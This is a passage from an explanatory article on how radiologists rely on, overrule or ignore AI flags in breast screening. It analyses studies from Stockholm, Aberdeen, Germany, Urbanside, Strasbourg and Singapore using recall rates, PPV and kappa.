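| Not recorded | 10 (0.7%) | 5 (50.0%) | 0 |

The readers recalled a larger share of women when they spent longer on the mammograms, but differences between the images could explain this. A calcified artery takes a few seconds to recognise, and looking longer would not make it suspicious. A faint distortion in the tissue takes longer to judge and is also more likely to need further tests. The decision may also have affected the time, since readers leaning towards recall presumably have more to discuss. To find out whether more time leads to more recalls, researchers would have to assign the time, for example by requiring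 half of the panels to spend at least a minute on every case.

Arbitration at this centre normally takes one to two minutes, and a routine first or second reading takes 30 to 60 seconds. Most of the AI's flags got less time than a routine reading. De Vries and colleagues take the speed as a sign that senior readers could assess the AI critically and override it quickly while keeping to the expected standards, but it could also mean that the reviews were cursory. The three cancers found in under 30 seconds show only that some cancers were easy to recognise once somebody looked again.

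The number of false alarms may have encouraged the readers to work quickly. They reviewed about 122 flags for every cancer they found. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating the system before the study, but time and governance constraints prevented it, so the team used cut-offs from older images. With stricter cut-offs, the AI would have sent the panel 896 examinations instead of 1,345 and still flagged ten of the 11 cancers. The other 449 reviews led to ten recalls and the detection of one cancer.

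### A German panel that recalled more

A German screening unit ran a similar study with a third product, Transpara, from August 2023 to February 2024. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two readers and for two readers plus AI, and subtracting the first from the second gives the counts for AI-only flags.

| | Stockholm | Aberdeen | German unit |
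|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 54,991 | 10,889 | 15,356 |
| AI-only flags (share of women) | 1,886 (3.4%) | 1,345 (12.4%) | 861 (5.6%) |
| Recalled | 86 (4.6%) | 55 (4.1%) | 149 (17.3%) |
| Cancers found | 19 | 11 | 10 |
| PPV | 22% | 20% | 6.7% |
| Cancers per 100 flags | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The German panel recalled about four times as large a share of the AI-only flags as the Stockholm and Aberdeen panels did, so panels evidently do not always reject nearly all such flags. Showing a score does not seem to explain the difference, because the German and Stockholm panels both saw scores, while the Aberdeen panel saw outlines.

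The extra recalls do not seem to have found many extra cancers. If the Stockholm and Aberdeen panels had been dismissing many cancers that a clinic could have confirmed, a panel that recalled patients much more readily would probably have found far more cancers per flag. The German panel found 1.2 per 100 flags, only slightly more than the others. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the three AI systems used different cut-offs on different populations, the cancer counts are small, and the German study had too little follow-up to identify later cancers either.

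### Two colleagues had already said no

Lunit (2025) announced the Stockholm findings as evidence of a "trust gap" between radiologists and AI. The researchers were more cautious when quoted in *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. They suggested that panels relied differently on a flag depending on whether it came from the AI or from a colleague, but acknowledged that the AI-flagged images might simply have contained signs that were less obvious to a radiologist.

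The comparison between one radiologist's flags and the AI's flags is uneven, even though one of three readers has found something in both cases. When only the AI flags a mammogram, two radiologists have found nothing, whereas when only one radiologist flags it, another radiologist and the AI have found nothing. A panel of radiologists is more likely to agree with a reading by someone with the same training, and it has some reason to, because if two experienced colleagues saw nothing, there may be nothing that a radiologist can see.

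The hospital chose panel members by availability, and they could include the radiologists who had originally read the mammogram. If this amounted to a random draw from the 11 radiologists, about 35% of AI-only flags would have gone to a panel with at least one member who had already read that mammogram as normal.

In their 2023 paper, Dembrower and colleagues proposed that panels were "nudged" towards a negative decision because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. Deference to colleagues and distrust of AI would both lower the recall rate, but they call for different remedies. If panels defer to colleagues, a service could hide the first readings from them. If they distrust the AI, better explanations or more experience with it might help.

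A fair comparison would need mammograms that a third radiologist flagged after two others had cleared them, and the trial had none. Researchers could also test the effect of the source by giving the same flagged mammograms to different panels and telling half the panels that the flags came from a colleague. Because the mammograms would be the same, they could not explain any difference in recall rates.

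### Why a high PPV does not prove distrust

The 22% PPV for AI-only flags is based on the 86 women whom the panels recalled. The panels did not recall the other 1,800 women, who may have been at much lower risk.

Suppose a panel recalls every woman whose chance of cancer it estimates at 2% or more, regardless of whether AI or a radiologist flagged her mammogram. The panel reviews 1,000 mammograms flagged by AI. In 950 of them, the marked area looks harmless and the chance of cancer is 0.2%. In the other 50, it looks worrying and the chance is 20%. The panel also reviews 1,000 mammograms flagged by radiologists. Of these, 860 look harmless and have the same 0.2% chance of cancer, and 140 look borderline and have a 3% chance.

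In an invented example, a panel recalls 5% of the women flagged by AI and finds cancer in 20% of those recalled. It recalls 14% of the women flagged by radiologists and finds cancer in 3% of those recalled. These figures closely resemble the Stockholm results, yet the panel applied the same standard to both groups and missed about two cancers in each. The real panels could also have dismissed 100 cancers and still produced the same recall rates and PPVs.

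The location data have a similar weakness. In all 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged, its mark was on the cancer that the biopsy confirmed. But the panels had accepted these flags, and panels are more likely to accept a flag when its mark is well placed. The marks on the dismissed flags could have been much less accurate.

Follow-up could reveal a double standard if there was one. Among the women whom the panels recalled after a flag from only one radiologist, the average risk of cancer was 3.4%. If the panels could broadly tell riskier cases from safer ones, their risk threshold for recall in that group was therefore no higher than about 3.4%. If more than 3.4% of the women they dismissed after an AI-only flag, or about 62 of the 1,800, had a cancer that further tests would have found, the panels must have applied a stricter standard to the AI's flags than to their colleagues'. A lower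 percentage would not show whether they had.

The double flags offer a test that would take far fewer cancers. The panels recalled 360 women after flags by two radiologists, and 2.5% had cancer. They dismissed 388 women whom the AI and one radiologist had flagged. Ten cancers among those 388 that a clinic could have confirmed at the time would be enough to suggest a stricter bar for the AI. (Both benchmarks rest on only nine cancers, so neither cut-off is exact.)

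### The missing follow-up

As of early December 2026, neither team had published interval-cancer results. The Stockholm researchers planned to follow women for 23 months, a period that ended for the last participants in May 2024. In Aberdeen, the three-year period ended only in October 2026. Lund University has announced interval-cancer counts from MASAI, a later Swedish trial, but they compare two ways of running a screening programme, not outcomes after individual flags.

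Panels also dismiss cancers that human readers have flagged, and Norwegian records give an idea of how many. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women, each screened by two radiologists without AI. Panels dismissed flags on 30,242 of them. Within two years, 117 of these women had an interval cancer, or 3.9 per 1,000, compared with about 1.7 per 1,000 among women whom neither radiologist had flagged. Another 277 had a cancer detected at the next screening round.

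Women whose flag from a radiologist was dismissed are therefore roughly twice as likely to develop an interval cancer as women without any flag, though the chance remains small. If the 1,800 dismissed AI-only flags in Stockholm carried the same risk, about seven interval cancers would follow, compared with about three among the same number of women without any flag. A handful of later cancers would therefore not indicate that the panels had treated the AI's flags worse than they treat radiologists' flags.

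The true number could well be higher, because AI systems flag many of the mammograms that precede interval cancers. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* covers 306,839 past British mammograms, of which 379 preceded an interval cancer. The AI flagged 152 of those 379.

As in London, though, a later cancer would not prove that the flag was right. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes 46 interval cancers that followed screening with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The AI marked 27 of them, but in 11 cases the mark was in the wrong place. Radiologists who reviewed all 46 examinations, knowing that cancer had followed, still classed 19 as truly negative. The Stockholm and Aberdeen teams will need to make similar checks.

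Doctors can also use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to look for cancer in a woman with a high AI score, instead of waiting to see whether it appears. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a separate trial in women who had normal mammograms but whom an AI rated as high risk. Screening failed to detect cancer early less than a fifth as often among women who also had an MRI scan as among those who did not. The AI in that trial predicted risk, and no panel had to agree that anything on the mammogram looked suspicious. An MRI scan can show cancers that a mammogram does not, so a panel can be right that a mammogram looks normal even when the woman has cancer.

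## What radiologists say and do when AI gives no reasons

Much of the argument that doctors ignore AI results because the AI gives no reasons goes back to a 2019 field study, done two years before the Stockholm trial began. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) watched radiologists in three departments of an American teaching hospital. In all three, unexplained AI results at first made the radiologists less certain. In two of them, including breast imaging, the radiologists mostly ignored the results.

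Later authors still make this argument. Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024), in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in Mammography Screening*, cite the hospital study when they warn that radiologists may dismiss AI findings that seem opaque. Conti, Capetti and colleagues, in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026), call explainable AI a key factor in helping radiologists work with these systems.

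But radiologists in the third department, which looked for lung cancer, regularly changed their minds because of AI results, even though these also came without explanations. So missing explanations alone were not enough to stop radiologists from using AI.

### Three departments at one hospital

The researchers spent more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists over ten months, took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The hospital, which they call Urbanside, used AI to look for lung and breast cancer and to estimate children's bone age, a measure of how mature the skeleton is. All three tools used neural networks and had good published accuracy. In each department, radiologists formed their own judgement before they looked at the AI's result. In most of the cases the researchers watched, the AI disagreed with the radiologist.

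| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI showed | Circles on a CT scan | Small shapes on a mammogram | An age in years and months |
| What radiologists could check it against | Many cross-sections of the chest, earlier scans | The mammogram, earlier mammograms, health records, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook |
| What they usually did | Investigated the result and regularly changed their reading | Looked briefly and dismissed it | Looked again and kept their own estimate |

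In one case, a chest radiologist, "Dr. T", had finished reading a CT scan when the AI circled three spots that he had not marked as nodules, the small round growths that can be early lung cancers. The circles puzzled him. He examined each spot to work out what the AI might have detected and how it fitted with his own reading. He rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

The AI circled those spots without explanation, so Dr. T found his own reasons for accepting two and rejecting one. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". Chest radiologists typically zoomed in on the circled spot, scrolled through the neighbouring cross-sections, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. A spot that continues from one cross-section to the next is probably a blood vessel, while one that ends abruptly is more likely to be a nodule.

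A paediatric radiologist, "Dr. D", put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, while the AI put it close to 10. She tried to find out why the AI's estimate was higher, but she had only the same X-ray and textbook to look at, and she kept her own estimate.

### Why the lung radiologists used the results

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors that could explain the difference, but leave testing them to future research. Radiologists may be more willing to investigate a result if they think the AI detects things they miss, if they have time, and if they have other images to check it against. The chest radiologists had rich images and a high opinion of their tool. The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day, averaged less than three minutes per patient, and mostly thought the AI added nothing.

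The kind of help each group needed probably mattered too. Chest radiologists struggled most with finding nodules among hundreds of similar white spots. A circle helps with that even without a reason, because radiologists can judge the spot themselves once they know where to look. Breast radiologists said finding an abnormality was easier than deciding whether it was likely to be cancer. A mark on something they have already seen and judged harmless gives them no new information. If so, a good written reason could be more useful in breast imaging than in lung imaging.

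Some of the breast radiologists' complaints were about missing reasons. One could not see why the AI had marked certain calcifications but not others that looked identical to her. An explanation might have shown her a difference she had overlooked or confirmed that there wasn't one.

When the breast radiologists described the AI marks they dismissed, however, they often gave reasons similar to those the Aberdeen readers later wrote down. The AI had marked normal scarring, unchanged calcifications, or a mass that was already there a couple of years earlier.

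The mammography tool also gave slightly more information than the boxes in London. A star stood for a mass, a triangle for a calcification and a plus sign for both. Naming the type of abnormality was one of the improvements that the London readers supported, but the Urbanside radiologists already had it and still dismissed most of the marks. (A label identifies the finding without saying what makes it suspicious, so this doesn't rule out that a fuller explanation would have helped.)

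False alarms could explain much of why radiologists dismissed the AI's marks. At a typical screening rate of 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 100 mammograms a day sees a cancer about every other day. If the AI marked extra areas on half of those mammograms, which fits the researchers' description, only about one in 80 of the women it marked would have had cancer, even if it never missed one. Radiologists who had checked such marks for years had good reason to expect the next one to be false.

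The lung tool also marked many areas that the radiologists had not, and the radiologists kept checking those marks. Lebovitz and colleagues don't report how many marks were right in either department, so the lung tool may simply have been more useful. One chest radiologist said she kept going back to it because "every now and then it picks up something real".

### What the hospital study could not establish

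The researchers had no long-term follow-up, so they could not tell whether the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore the AI. In one case, a radiologist had called a woman back because of a suspicious area that the AI had not marked. A week later, a colleague judged the area benign from the new images. Following the AI might have spared the woman the extra imaging, but nobody knows whether she later developed cancer. So although the study shows how radiologists treat unexplained results, it cannot show why they overrule accurate ones.

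Lebovitz and colleagues write that explanations may make it possible for doctors to use AI results but don't guarantee that they will, because checking an explanation also takes time and doctors have to be willing to spend it. They point out that developers could already produce heat maps for the bone-age algorithm, but the hospital's version did not include them.

The situation may be different for readers using newer breast-screening systems. Lebovitz and colleagues trace the spread of tools like Urbanside's to a 2003 American rule that required insurers to pay for their use, although the vendor had updated Urbanside's tool several times since. The Google system in the English evaluation flagged about one woman in 15. With far fewer flags, readers have more time for each one and perhaps more reason to take it seriously.

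### What Swedish breast radiologists asked for

Högberg and colleagues surveyed the members of Sweden's society of breast imaging in late 2021, and 47 of 105 replied. Twenty-five said they would trust AI assessments of screening examinations to a high or somewhat high degree, 18 were uncertain, and four had little trust. Some of the uncertain respondents still supported using AI in screening, since 38 of the 47 were positive or somewhat positive about it, according to *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a companion paper on the same survey.

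Respondents also rated how much different kinds of information would help them decide whether to trust an assessment. The table shows how many answered "to a high degree" or "to a somewhat high degree".

| Information | Respondents (of 47) |
|---|---|
| How the system continues to learn once in use | 39 (83%) |
| Which data the developers trained it on | 36 (77%) |
| How people labelled the training images | 35 (74%) |
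| What in the image caused the risk score | 35 (74%) |
| Which kinds of experts helped develop it | 32 (68%) |
| What would have to differ in the image to change the score | 28 (60%) |
| The underlying code or algorithms | 17 (36%) |

Only two of these items, what caused the score and what would change it, explain a particular result. The rest concern how the system was developed and how it works in general. Most respondents wanted to know what in the image had caused the score, but just as many wanted to know how people had labelled the training images. They rated each item separately and could say yes to everything, so the answers don't show what they would give up to get an explanation.

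The written comments were mostly about whether the AI works. Some respondents wanted to test a system on their own images first, and some said their trust depended on the product or the difficulty of the case. Their requirements included the ability to compare an examination with earlier ones. One respondent thought radiologists did not need to know what had caused a score, and compared this to magnetic resonance images, whose underlying physics and algorithms few radiologists understand.

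Two-thirds (31 of 47) thought they were competent to judge whether an AI assessment was correct. Högberg and colleagues found no clear link between trust and either knowledge of AI or experience with it, but with 47 people they could easily have missed a modest one.

### Proof that it works, and advice on what to do

Clinicians who say they would trust AI more if they knew more about it may want evidence of its accuracy. In *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore who had each read at least 500 mammograms with AI rated how confident different kinds of evidence would make them. Tests on local data averaged 9.3 out of 10, use in line with national guidelines 8.8, and the vendor's own analyses 5.8. A hospital could test the AI on local data without explaining why it flagged any particular mammogram.

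In interviews for the same study, radiologists complained about marks that matched nothing in the other view of the breast, about false alarms after surgery and about the lack of comparison with earlier mammograms. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) found similar complaints in a survey of American breast radiologists. About three-quarters named surgical scars as a leading source of false alarms. Lack of trust was a barrier to adopting AI for 63% of them, and cost was a barrier for 72%. Their distrust could come from missing explanations, false alarms or both.

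Choice experiments reveal priorities better, because respondents must accept one drawback to avoid another. In *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (2022), 66 American radiologists repeatedly chose one of two hypothetical AI tools or no AI. They preferred a tool that found 94% of cancers and marked fewer than a quarter of examinations, and they wanted to see its marks only after finishing their own reading.

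Hendrix, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, surveyed American primary care providers, who refer women for mammograms but do not read them. The survey covered six features, including how understandable the AI's decisions were. In a later summary of the results, Ahluwalia, Schapira and colleagues (2025) wrote that to trust the AI, these clinicians needed it to be highly sensitive, confirmed by a radiologist and trained on a diverse population, but did not list understandability.

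*Primary Care Provider Preferences Regarding Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Cancer Screening* reports a survey by Ahluwalia and colleagues, who invited 733 providers, most at two hospitals in Pennsylvania, and analysed 99 responses. The most popular output was a recommended time until the next screening test, which 52% chose for colonoscopy, 39% for mammograms and 37% for lung scans. No more than 16% preferred a five-year probability of cancer for any test. These clinicians mostly wanted to know what to do next, and an AI can recommend an interval without giving a reason.

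The same survey asked how an AI should explain its recommendation for or against follow-up after a mammogram. A third (33%) chose a risk percentage with the patient's most relevant risk factors, 18% chose outlines around suspicious masses and 8% chose an estimate of breast density. Another 23% had no preference, which could mean they liked all the methods equally or wanted none, and 17% did not answer. A list of risk factors makes sense for a doctor deciding when to send someone for a test, but would be little use to a panel looking at a box on a mammogram.

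A screening service could also tell radiologists which of the AI flags they dismissed later turned out to be cancers. They could then learn which kinds of flag deserve a second look, even if the AI never gave a reason. The Swedish survey came closest to covering this, but its question was about feedback from radiologists to the AI. Thirty of the 47 respondents said they would trust a system more if it kept learning from radiologists' assessments.

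### Wishes and behaviour

Doctors who say they want explanations may not use them in a busy clinic. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists who tried explainable AI to determine how far lung cancer had spread said they were more willing to adopt it than a version without explanations. But in *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, a survey about AI that looks for growths in the bowel, one participant said doctors had no time to check an explanation during a colonoscopy. Another wanted explanations for research but not for clinical work.

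The surveys are also small, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. The response rate was about 45% in Sweden, 14% in the primary care survey and 7% in the survey by Nenow and colleagues. All 17 eligible radiologists answered in Singapore, but they came from one department and nine were junior trainees. Only 14 of the 99 primary care respondents said they had used AI in clinical practice, so most were describing what they would want from tools they had not used.

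What radiologists expect from AI can differ a good deal from what its users report. In a survey of 215 American breast radiologists, 59% of those without AI expected it to reduce recalls, while 35% of those who used it said it had done so, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. For biopsies, the figures were 36% and 9%. The survey compared different people rather than tracking changes of mind, but it is a reason not to rely on doctors' predictions about tools they have not used.

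Lebovitz and colleagues found similarly positive attitudes to new technology in all three departments at Urbanside, but only the chest radiologists regularly acted on the AI's results. The paediatric radiologists had been especially keen on their tool, because comparing an X-ray with a set of standard images seemed an ideal job for a computer. Once they had it, it rarely led them to change an estimate.

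## Strasbourg and Singapore: measuring agreement between doctors and models

Doctors' opinions of AI are a poor guide to how they use it, so researchers have to measure what doctors do with its results. They usually measure agreement, the share of cases in which the doctor and the AI reach the same answer. Agreement is easy to calculate, but in screening it can be close to 100% even when doctors dismiss every cancer that only the AI has found.

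A study in Strasbourg and a smaller test in Singapore used more informative measures. In Strasbourg, researchers counted how often radiologists overruled a first reader who was right and how often they overruled one who was wrong. The Singapore test examined an AI tool that recommends when patients should return after a colonoscopy. Testers scored each recommendation separately from the facts behind it.

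### What an assurance study is

An assurance study is a structured test meant to justify confidence in a system, before or during its use. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. The tester starts with a claim that could be false, such as "radiologists who use this system miss no more cancers than before", then collects evidence and explains why it supports the claim. The developer, the hospital or an outside firm can do the testing. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* gives outside firms a particularly important role because they can verify a system independently.

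The right measure depends on the claim being tested. High agreement between doctors and an AI supports the claim that the AI reads mammograms much as doctors do, but it is weak evidence that doctors find more cancers with the AI's help. The AI can help a doctor find an additional cancer only in a case where the doctor, reading alone, would have disagreed with it.

### The Strasbourg experiment

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A first reader, either one of five radiologists or an AI system called Breast-SlimView, had already drawn boxes around anything suspicious. Breast-SlimView is made by the French company Hera-MI, which is among the authors' affiliations. Four other radiologists then acted as second readers. They could accept the boxes, dismiss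 them or add their own, and their decision was final, with no arbitration.

For each second reader and each woman, a computer randomly chose whether the boxes would come from the AI or from a radiologist, and whether to tell the reader the source. The boxes looked the same either way and had no scores, labels or explanations.

The team counted each breast separately, so 220 women and four second readers gave 1,760 double readings. Pathology confirmed the cancers, and two years of normal follow-up confirmed the healthy cases.

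The team set the AI's operating point so that its sensitivity would match the radiologists'. On its own, the AI caught 83.6% of the cancers, and the average first radiologist caught 84.3%. But the AI's specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists, so it raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

The readers had no earlier mammograms to compare, so they could not overrule the AI for the most common reason in Aberdeen, which was that nothing had changed since the earlier mammograms. They also saw far more cancer than they would in a screening service, which may have made them more vigilant.

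### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Leaving aside who was right, the published counts reduce to a simple table.

| | Second reader recalls | Second reader does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader recalls | 504 | 206 | 710 |
| First reader does not | 75 | 975 | 1,050 |
| Total | 579 | 1,181 | 1,760 |

Percent agreement is the share of readings in which both made the same decision: (504 + 975) / 1,760, or 84.0%.

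Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The first readers recalled 40.3% of the time and the second readers 32.9%. If they had recalled at random at those rates, both would have recalled in 40.3% × 32.9% = 13.3% of readings and neither in 59.7% × 67.1% = 40.0%, for a total agreement of 53.3%.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the readers got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

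κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.840 − 0.533) / (1 − 0.533) = 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Sossavi and colleagues report 86.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.706, but the counts in their table give different values for both. The table does match the accuracy they report for the second readers' decisions, so the mismatch probably comes from its counts of the first readers' decisions. For instance, it lists 394 false alarms by first readers, while the specificities in the paper imply about 305. Rates that depend on these counts are therefore approximate.

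Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but it treats every disagreement as equally bad. A second reader who copied the first reader's decision every time would score 1, the maximum. In Strasbourg, copying every decision would have lowered the share of correct final decisions from 82.9% to 74.7%.

### Overruling right and wrong results

Splitting the same readings by whether the first reader was right shows how useful the disagreements were.

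| First reader's decision | Readings | Overruled by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled a breast with cancer | 316 | 13 (4.1%) |
| Recalled a breast without cancer | 394 | 193 (49.0%) |
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38.5%) |
| Passed a healthy breast as normal | 998 | 55 (5.5%) |

The second readers dismissed 4.1% of the correct recalls and 49.0% of the wrong ones. That is much better than rejecting recalls at random, but they still let about half of the wrong recalls stand. The table combines AI and human first readers, so neither percentage describes how the second readers treated the AI's recalls in particular.

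These rates come close to measuring appropriate reliance. But for a yes-or-no decision, a single overall score for appropriate reliance is identical to the accuracy of the final decisions (82.9% here), because following a correct first reader and overruling a wrong one both give a correct decision. In a screening service, nearly all of that score would come from healthy women, so a study has to report the rates for right and wrong recalls separately.

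Reliance also implies that the AI influenced the doctor, and the Strasbourg study could not show whether it did. The second readers accepted 303 correct recalls, but they did not record what they would have decided without the boxes. They may have found many of those cancers anyway.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, solved this problem by collecting the doctor's answer first. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. At least a day later they did so again with an AI's estimate in view. Because the answers were numbers, the team could define reliance by movement:

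- Appropriate reliance: the clinician moved towards the AI's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first answer, or did not move towards it when it was not.
- Under-reliance: the AI's estimate was closer, but the clinician did not move towards it.
- Over-reliance: the AI's estimate was no closer, but the clinician moved towards it anyway.

Seeing the AI's estimate doubled the clinicians' agreement with it, from 35% to 70%. Agreement rates don't measure whether that reliance was appropriate, however, and it was inappropriate in about a third of cases (it was appropriate in 65.8%).

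Nicolson and colleagues also distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A radiologist can distrust an AI and still follow it in a particular case because the mark looks convincing.

### What changed when the AI read first

Sossavi and colleagues estimated two effects of using AI instead of a human first reader. The total effect is the change in the accuracy of the final decisions. The controlled direct effect is the change that would remain if the AI and the human first reader were right equally often. It is meant to isolate how second readers respond to the AI and to the human.

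The total effect was negative, with final decisions correct in 80.8% of readings after the AI, compared with 85.0% after a human first reader. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the paper's account of the missed cancers.

| | Human first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of breasts with cancer | 172 | 196 |
| Recalled in the end | 156 (90.7%) | 167 (85.2%) |
| Missed by both readers | 16 | 16 |
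| Flagged first, then dismissed | 0 | 13 |
| Readings of breasts without cancer | 708 | 684 |
| Recalled needlessly | 116 (16.4%) | 140 (20.5%) |

The second readers made 748 correct and 132 incorrect decisions after a human, odds of about 5.7 to 1. After the AI, they made 711 correct and 169 incorrect, odds of about 4.2 to 1. Dividing the odds after the AI by the odds after a human gives an odds ratio of about 0.74. The paper's model estimates it at 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.97.

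Sossavi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the AI's false alarms, which explain most of it. They do not explain why the second readers also missed more cancers when they read after the AI. All 13 correct recalls that the second readers dismissed had come from the AI. If they had accepted those 13, they would have recalled 180 of 196 cancers (91.8%), slightly more than they recalled after a human first reader. So the AI arm's lower sensitivity came entirely from second readers overruling correct AI flags.

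The team added the first reader's correctness to the model to estimate the controlled direct effect, and the odds ratio rose to 2.14 (interval 1.45 to 3.15). The odds of a correct final decision were therefore about twice as high when the AI had done the first reading as when an equally accurate first reading came from a doctor. The team concludes that second readers scrutinised AI results more closely and were better at correcting the AI's mistakes.

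This conclusion may be right, but the odds ratio combines cases in which the first reader was right with cases in which the first reader was wrong, and the two need separate estimates. The team found that the apparent advantage came mostly from corrected false alarms. When the first reader had correctly flagged a cancer, the second readers did worse after the AI.

The AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot, so the second readers could have corrected more of them without looking any harder. The team randomised who read first but could not randomise whether that reader was right. A mammogram that one radiologist misreads is likely to mislead another, whereas an AI can make mistakes that any radiologist would notice. The second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on benign macrocalcifications (large, usually harmless specks of calcium), but only 21% of those on benign masses.

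### The 13 dismissed cancers

If the AI flagged its usual 83.6% of the cancers in its arm, it made roughly 164 correct recalls. The second readers dismissed 13 of these, about 8%, but none of the roughly 150 correct recalls made by human first readers. The difference is unlikely to be chance, although the 13 dismissals may involve only a few different cancers, since four radiologists read each case. In London, panels dismissed roughly 4% of the AI's correct flags on cancers that screening had found at the time.

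Missing explanations cannot account for the difference by themselves, because the human readers' boxes came without explanations too. Nor can distrust of anything labelled "AI", at least not for all of the cases. In six of the 13, the second reader had not been told who had drawn the boxes. (Some may have guessed, since the AI marked more areas.)

The remaining differences are in what the AI marked and how it marked it. Most of the dismissed cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the tumours may have been hard to see, that false alarms may have overloaded the readers, or that some boxes were too large or too small to direct attention to the right spot. In one example, the AI marked a cancer in the right breast and a harmless area in the left, and the second reader dismissed the cancer.

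An explanation might still have helped readers recognize some of these cancers. A note pointing out a faint asymmetry could have persuaded a reader who had looked at the box and seen nothing. The study did not test this, but its cases would suit such a test better than London's interval cancers, because screening had detected all of them, while many of London's may have been invisible on the earlier mammogram.

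### Telling readers who drew the boxes

The team randomised disclosure, which makes its effect easier to interpret. Second readers corrected the first reader's mistake in 19.1% of readings when they knew who the first reader was, and in 13.6% when they did not. These percentages match 84 and 60 corrections out of 440 readings each, so they appear to be shares of all readings in each group, including those with no mistake to correct. They can't be compared directly with the 49% of wrong recalls corrected in the pooled table.

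The disclosed group dismissed seven correct AI flags and the concealed group dismissed six. Knowing the source seems to have helped readers reject wrong results without making them reject many more correct ones, though 13 cases are too few to rule out a moderate increase.

A likely reason is that the readers knew what to expect from the AI. Before the study, they had reviewed ten practice cases and a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common mistakes. A reader who knows that the AI often flags harmless calcium has good reason to doubt a box around it, but only if they know that the AI drew the box. If so, general information about the AI improved the readers' decisions without any explanation of the particular result.

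The analysis estimates a single effect of disclosure for human and AI first readers together, so it does not show how much of the effect was specific to AI. Some of the improvement could have come from learning that a box was a colleague's.

### High agreement with no benefit

About a fifth of the readings in Strasbourg were of breasts with cancer, so missed cancers visibly affected the statistics. In an ordinary screening service, where cancer is much rarer, such misses have little effect.

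Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer. The AI flags 300 women, and the doctors recall 290 of them and nobody else. The ten they dismiss all have cancers that only the AI found. The doctors and the AI agree on 9,990 of the 10,000 women, or 99.9%, and kappa is 0.98, but the AI has led to no additional cancer diagnoses.

The example is extreme because every disputed flag is a cancer, but the same arithmetic applies to other cases. If 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, the doctors' decisions about those 60 can change percent agreement by at most 0.6 percentage points.

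In the Stockholm trial, the panels' final decisions matched the AI's for 94.7% of women. The panels recalled 19 women whose cancers only the AI had flagged. If they had sent all 19 home, agreement would still have been 94.7%, and kappa would have fallen from 0.31 to 0.30. Kappa is low in both cases because the AI flagged more than twice as many women as the panels recalled, and most of the women it flagged were healthy.

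Some studies exclude the important disagreements. *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2021) compared an AI with radiologists on 120 cancers that a Swedish screening programme had found. The AI gave 86% of them its highest risk score. But because every woman in the study had a cancer diagnosed at the screen being studied, the comparison could not include false alarms or cancers that the AI flagged and the doctors dismissed.

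Even among these cancers, the AI more often failed to outline the ones that the radiologists most needed help with. It outlined 89% of the cancers that both radiologists had detected, but only 47% of those that one of them had missed. The radiologists could see the AI's output as they read, so some of the agreement may have come from following it.

### Singapore: the right advice from a wrong fact

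The Singapore test used text rather than images. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A pathologist then examines the polyps, and the patient needs a date for the next colonoscopy. Changi General Hospital had built a tool, based on a large language model, that reads both doctors' reports, extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and uses an American guideline to recommend how long to wait before the next colonoscopy.

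SoftServe, a consulting company, tested the tool in a programme that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, required an outside tester and an application that was already in use or about to be.

AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* describes a test on about 100 old, anonymised cases, for which the hospital and its specialists supplied the correct facts and advice. SoftServe compared the tool's facts and advice with the specialists'. It also checked whether the extracted facts were consistent with each other (a patient with no adenomas cannot have a largest adenoma) and whether the advice followed from the guideline. The work took about 30 hours.

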